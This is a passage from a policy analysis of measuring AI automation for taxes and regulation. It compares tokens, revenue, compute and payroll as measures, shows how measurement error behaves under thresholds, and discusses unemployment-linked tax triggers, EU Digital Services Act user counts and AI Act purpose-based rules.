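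Faivre and Cen warn that firms could also relabel a system, or change its design slightly, to put it just outside a definition of AI. A tax on AI activities would lead firms to describe more of their work as something else, and a tax on AI companies might lead them to split into separate businesses. One remedy they discuss is to tax a company as an AI seller if it markets a product as AI. A company that relabelled its product to avoid the tax would then lose the benefit of the word "AI" in its marketing. The remedy would be weaker against the contractor on route 3, which sells decided claims and could stop mentioning AI without changing its price.

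### What each measure records on the four routes

The second table assumes honest reporting, so any errors come from the measures themselves. It uses the earlier figures for the claims company, with AI priced at $10 per million tokens and a model of 100 billion parameters. It also assumes that route 2 uses as many tokens as route 1 and that the contractor on route 3 spends $200,000 on AI.

| Measure | 1. AI service | 2. Own system | 3. Contractor with AI | 4. Contractor abroad |
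|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the 40 jobs automated? | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the contractor | No |
| Robot count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capitalized software | $0, apart from any set-up costs | Up to $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Labour share (60% before) | 38.3% | 42% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Employer reports | 40 jobs | 40 jobs lost, 4 created | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Tokens | 60 billion | 60 billion, counted only by the company | 20 billion, under the contractor's name | 0 |
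| AI sales revenue | $600,000 | $0 | $200,000, under the contractor's name | $0 |
| Compute | 1.2 × 10^22 operations, in the provider's total | The same, but recorded outside the company only if it rents chips | 4 × 10^21 operations, in the total of the contractor's provider | 0 |

The robot count misses all of the automation because the automation is software. Measuring capitalized software misses the rented AI on routes 1 and 3. The labour share falls as much on route 4, where people do the work, as on route 1.

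If employers report honestly, their reports are accurate for routes 1, 2 and 4. Reports for route 3 may still be wrong, because the company may not know that a program decides its claims. Honest reporting is a much stronger assumption for this measure than for the others, because the employer is the main source of information on why a job was lost.

Measuring tokens, AI revenue and compute can distinguish a claims company's contractor that uses AI from one that employs people abroad, but only if the government can see the contractor's AI purchases and link them to the claims company. None of these measures shows whether the AI replaced claims handlers or assisted them.

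Combining records would help more than relying on one. Payroll records would show that 40 jobs had gone, and an AI invoice of $600,000 would make route 1 much more likely than route 4. To hide the automation, the company would have to falsify a payroll record that its workers rely on, or persuade its AI provider to leave out a sale. On route 2, it could hide the automation by not reporting the model it runs on its own chips.

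## How accurate a measure must be for each use

Even if the claims company reports its payroll and AI invoices honestly, a government that combines them can only estimate how much of the company's work a program does. Whether the estimate is accurate enough depends on what the government uses it for.

### One measure, three uses

Suppose a rule applies to firms that have automated more than 30% of their tasks, and the government's measure has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of measurements fall within 10 points of the truth. A firm that has automated 25% of its tasks will measure above 30% in 31% of cases, and a firm that has automated 10% will do so in about 2% of cases.

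The table applies the rule to 1,000 invented firms, of which it should cover 20.

| Tasks really automated | Firms | Chance of measuring above 30% | Firms caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 2.3% | 20 |
| 25% | 80 | 30.9% | 25 |
| 40% | 20 | 84.1% | 17 |

A safety regulator could use this measure to decide which firms to inspect. If it inspected only firms that measured above 30%, it would visit 62 firms instead of 1,000, find 17 of the 20 that the rule covers, and waste 45 visits. If a tax office billed the same 62 firms, 45 of the bills would go to firms that owed nothing.

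The tax office could allow for error by charging only firms that measure above about 46%. A firm exactly at 30% would then have a 5% chance of being wrongly charged, but a firm at 40% would go uncharged 74% of the time. If the office kept the 30% line, it would need a measure with a standard error of about 3 points for the firm at 25% to be wrongly charged only 5% of the time.

The original measure would be accurate enough for statisticians who wanted only the average. The true average for the 1,000 firms is 11.8%, and the estimate would have a standard error of only 0.3 points because some errors offset others. But errors that many firms share do not cancel. A measure cannot fall below zero, so it would tend to overstate automation at firms that have automated very little, which alone would raise the average by about 0.75 points. The Census Bureau's new question on AI use had a larger effect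 of this kind, raising the measured share from about 10% to about 17%.

Even a national figure can be badly wrong if it counts the firms above a threshold. In this example it would be 6.2% instead of 2%, because far more firms are below the threshold than above it, so measurement errors wrongly put more firms above it than below it.

Measurement errors largely cancel out in a total across many firms, but not in one firm's bill. If 1,000 firms had each automated 40% of their tasks, a tax of $5,000 per percentage point should raise $200 million. The standard error of the total would be about $1.6 million, less than 1%, but each firm's $200,000 bill would have a standard error of $50,000. Only overcharged firms would appeal, and if they all won, the government would collect about $180 million.

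### Cliff edges and gradual rates

A threshold makes small errors expensive. A firm that measures 40% pays $100,000 under either a flat charge of $100,000 on any firm above 30% or a charge of $10,000 for each point above 30%. But if a firm at 30% is measured at 31% by mistake, it pays $100,000 under the flat charge and $10,000 under the per-point charge.

A firm that measures 31% owes $100,000 under the flat charge and $10,000 under the gradual one. If its accountants can argue the figure down to 29% for $30,000, paying them saves money only under the flat charge. For a firm at 45%, a two-point reduction saves nothing under the flat charge and $20,000 under the gradual one, which is still less than the fee.

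If the fee were $5,000, the gradual rate would cause more disputes, because every firm well above 30% could gain from disputing. So the advantage of a gradual rate depends on disputes being fairly expensive. A gradual rate also reduces wrong charges but doesn't eliminate them. The firm that has really automated 25% of its tasks would pay $31,000 on average under the flat charge and $20,000 under the gradual one.

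Safety duties are harder to apply gradually, since a firm either has to test its system or it does not. A regulator can still phase them in, for example by requiring a short report at one level of use and an outside audit at a higher one. Wrongly placing a firm above either threshold then does less harm than it would if a single threshold triggered every duty.

### Two measures at once

H.R. 10044, Casar's token tax bill, would charge AI providers the larger of a token amount and a revenue amount, which are $12,000 and $18,000 on route 1. If the provider relabelled half of its revenue from the claims company as consulting, the revenue amount would fall to $9,000, but the provider would still owe the $12,000 token amount. Relabelling would save it $6,000, compared with $9,000 under a tax on revenue alone.

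The drawback is that the larger of two uncertain measures tends to be too high. Suppose the 30% rule used two measures with unrelated errors, each with a standard error of 10 points. If the rule applied whenever either measure exceeded 30%, it would catch the firm at 25% about 52% of the time, up from 31% with one measure. If both had to exceed 30%, it would catch that firm only 10% of the time. But it would then miss 29% of firms at 40%, and any firm could escape by gaming whichever measure was easier. A government should therefore use the larger measure if it mainly fears gaming, and require both if it mainly fears charging the wrong firms.

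### Tying the rate to national unemployment

A government can also set a tax rate without firm-level data. H.R. 10044 still requires data on each provider's tokens and revenue, but its tax rates rise with national unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the unemployment rate from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, with a standard error of a little over 0.1 percentage points. No company can change that rate by relabelling its costs.

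Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a bill with a different kind of trigger, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). If unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, regulators and federal grant and loan programmes would have to put employment first in their decisions. A second bill would tax AI companies' revenue at progressive rates to fund retraining.

These designs partly answer Choi and Connell's objection that a fixed policy commits a government to one forecast. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, makes this case for H.R. 10044 in a statement that Rep. Greg Casar published, arguing that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of jobs. Casar has also suggested adjusting the rate to meet a jobs goal, much as US regulators reset the fee every quarter for the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access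 (Casar).

The weakness of linking the tax to unemployment is that unemployment rises for many reasons. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed it to nearly 15%, and the tax would have been heaviest for AI providers in a month when AI had almost nothing to do with job losses. H.R. 10044 would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies, according to PolicyRisk, but an ordinary recession might not qualify. A provider whose customers all used AI to help their staff would also pay the higher rate.

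Displacement can also leave the unemployment rate unchanged, as it would if the 40 claims handlers all found worse-paid work. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study such effects, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work.

The form of the trigger also matters. A 2025 proposal summarised by Senator Bennet's office (2025) would extend unemployment benefits by 13 weeks when the three-month average unemployment rate reaches 5.5%, or when the national average is at least half a point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The second test catches a sudden recession early but would miss slow displacement. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points a month, it could go from 4% to 5.4% in about three years without meeting either test. Sen. Ron Wyden's October 2026 bill, which its sponsors present as preparation for AI job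 losses, sets its highest trigger at 8.5% unemployment, when benefits could last 52 weeks, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

National triggers suit programmes that help everyone who is out of work, but they cannot help a safety regulator, which has to know which firms to regulate.

### How the EU counts a platform's users

Some safety rules already depend on how heavily people use a service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to do more to protect consumers and stop illegal content. The average covers six months, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*, so a single busy month has less effect.

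Platforms have gone to court over user counts, even though users seem easier to count than automated tasks. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the sales by others make it an "online platform" under the law. The European Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on other sellers' share of sales by value.

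The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains. The law counts everyone who sees the other sellers' information, whether or not they buy. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen it, partly because some product pages looked the same whoever was selling, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it. Zalando's share of sales was a weak guide to its share of viewers, and the other sellers' pages needed to reach only about 54% of visitors to put Zalando over the threshold. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reported that Zalando said it would keep contesting the classification.

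By the same reasoning, a firm that could not separate the AI that decides claims from the AI that helps its claims handlers would have to count all of it as automation. That would give firms a strong reason to keep good logs, but it would be harsh on a small firm that had never needed them.

The Commission uses the same count to set the yearly fee that large platforms pay, in proportion to their users, to cover the cost of supervising them. It took user estimates for every platform from SensorTower and Similarweb, two firms that measure traffic to apps and websites. It did not rely on the platforms' own figures because the platforms used different methods and some kept their data confidential.

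A charge that divides a fixed cost among firms can use a biased measure, provided the bias is the same percentage for every firm. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers platforms reported. The General Court rejected that argument and accepted a common method, because the fee depends on each platform's size relative to the others. Suppose three platforms with 50, 100 and 150 million users share a cost of €30 million in proportion to their users. They pay €5, €10 and €15 million. If the method overstates all three user counts by 20%, the bills stay the same. If it overstates only the second, that platform pays €11.25 million and the other two pay less.

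The Commission lost the case on procedure. It had attached its counting method to each fee decision, but the law required a delegated act, a type of EU rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court annulled the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The platforms did not get their money back in the meantime, The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) reported.

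The judges also said that the user count must mean the same thing for both the threshold and the fee, since the law does not provide for two definitions. A legislature that wants a rough count for one purpose and a careful count for another must write both into the law. For an automation measure, it would be safer to put the method in the law or in formal regulations from the start, because firms will challenge anything officials add later.

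### Counting business users and revenue

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to general-purpose AI models. Besides setting a threshold for training compute, it lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including the model's reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

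This count measures how many firms have access to a model but not how much they use it. A claims company in Paris on route 1 would count as one user whether it bought 60 billion tokens a year or sent a single request. On route 2 it would probably not count, because it could download an open-weight model without registering with the developer. A contractor on route 3 would count once, even if it decided claims for 50 insurers.

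California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, place their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, whereas the $200 million test in Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would require someone to decide which part comes from AI. A company's accounts already contain its total revenue, and auditors usually check it.

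Revenue is a better guide to which companies can afford compliance staff than to which models are dangerous. A laboratory funded by investors, with no sales, would avoid the heaviest duties however capable its model. Those duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and training-compute thresholds, so a developer can also avoid them by training more efficiently.

### Whether heavy use means more harm

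All these rules assume that wider use makes a system more dangerous. In the Zalando case, the General Court reasoned that a large marketplace can help sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population. Similarly, a claims program that wrongly refuses 1% of claims harms 20 people a year at an insurer with 2,000 annual claims and 2,000 people a year at one with 200,000.

Expected harm depends on two other things as well:

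expected harm = number of uses × chance of a failure per use × damage per failure

Damage per failure can vary even more than the number of uses, as three invented systems show.

| System | Uses a year | Chance of failure | Damage per failure | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts routine letters | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Decides insurance claims | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $2 million |
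| Takes over a power grid in an emergency | 2 | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $20 million |

Ranking these systems by use puts them in the reverse order of the harm they could do. A regulator that examined only the most heavily used system would inspect the letter-drafting tool and ignore the power grid system. The figures are illustrative, and a real letter-drafting tool could do more damage than assumed here, for example by leaking customers' medical details. But no adjustment to the token count would reveal the difference between the three systems, because they differ in what they do.

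Within one row, the amount of use is a good guide to expected harm. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of claims a program decides doubles the expected harm. Use therefore works much better for comparing two claims programs than for comparing a claims program with one that writes letters.

### Rules that depend on purpose

A rule can instead depend on what a system is for. The EU's AI Act also lists "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. A system intended for one of these is normally high-risk from its first use, so no one has to count anything. The rule covers companies that run an open-weight model in their own offices as well as those that buy an AI service. Officials still have to find out that the system exists.

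The regulator has to classify systems instead, and the boundaries can be odd. The list includes a health insurer that uses AI to price a policy but omits a private insurer that uses AI to refuse a claim. The claims company could automate all 100 of its jobs without appearing on the list.

The AI Act also exempts some systems that serve a listed purpose from the high-risk label, such as those that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare the ground for a person's own assessment, unless they profile people. The provider first judges whether its system is exempt and must document that judgement. The judgement is close to the distinction between automation and augmentation, which firm-level measures cannot make. An insurer could also ask a handler to approve 400 of the program's decisions a day, with just over a minute for each, and say that a person decides.

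Classification is still easier here than in a tax. The regulator has to find out who makes one type of decision, not what share of the whole company's work is automated. It can look at the system, its logs and how long handlers spend on each case. The people affected can also help, because the AI Act requires companies to tell individuals when they use listed systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. A person who has lost money because of a decision has a good reason to challenge a false account of how the company made it.

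Regulators can't classify every AI system by its purpose, because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will use it for. The AI Act therefore classifies ordinary systems by purpose and general-purpose models by compute and reach.

### Where a count of use belongs in AI rules

The case for basing AI rules on deployment intensity is reasonable. Providers already bill for use, so the data exist for most customers. A threshold spares small firms the cost of complying, and a count of use lets a regulator with few inspectors start where a fault would affect the most people. Faivre and Cen add that taxing a measurable activity can change firms' behaviour without a settled definition of AI, and that the revenue could pay for oversight. The Digital Services Act fee already pays for supervision this way.

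The case against such a measure is strongest where a threshold on it decides who is exempt. A firm that rarely uses a dangerous system would have no duties, and neither would a firm that ran its own model without reporting it. Faivre and Cen also think that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for a tax. The same objection applies to exempting light use, since an applicant whom a program rejects because of race is no better off if the program rejected only ten people that year.

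Regulators can use a system's purpose to decide whether it must meet basic duties, such as keeping records and letting people appeal. They can use how much each firm uses such systems to decide which firms to inspect first and how much each pays towards the cost. Errors in measuring use are then tolerable, because a firm whose use is underestimated still has the basic duties.

An insurance regulator that takes this approach could count the claims that a program decides instead of tokens. That count is closer to the harm and does not change when a new model uses more hidden reasoning. The claims company knows how many claims it handles on every route, and claimants have their own copies of the decisions. On routes 3 and 4, the company would also have to find out whether a program or a person made each decision, and it could require that information in its contract.
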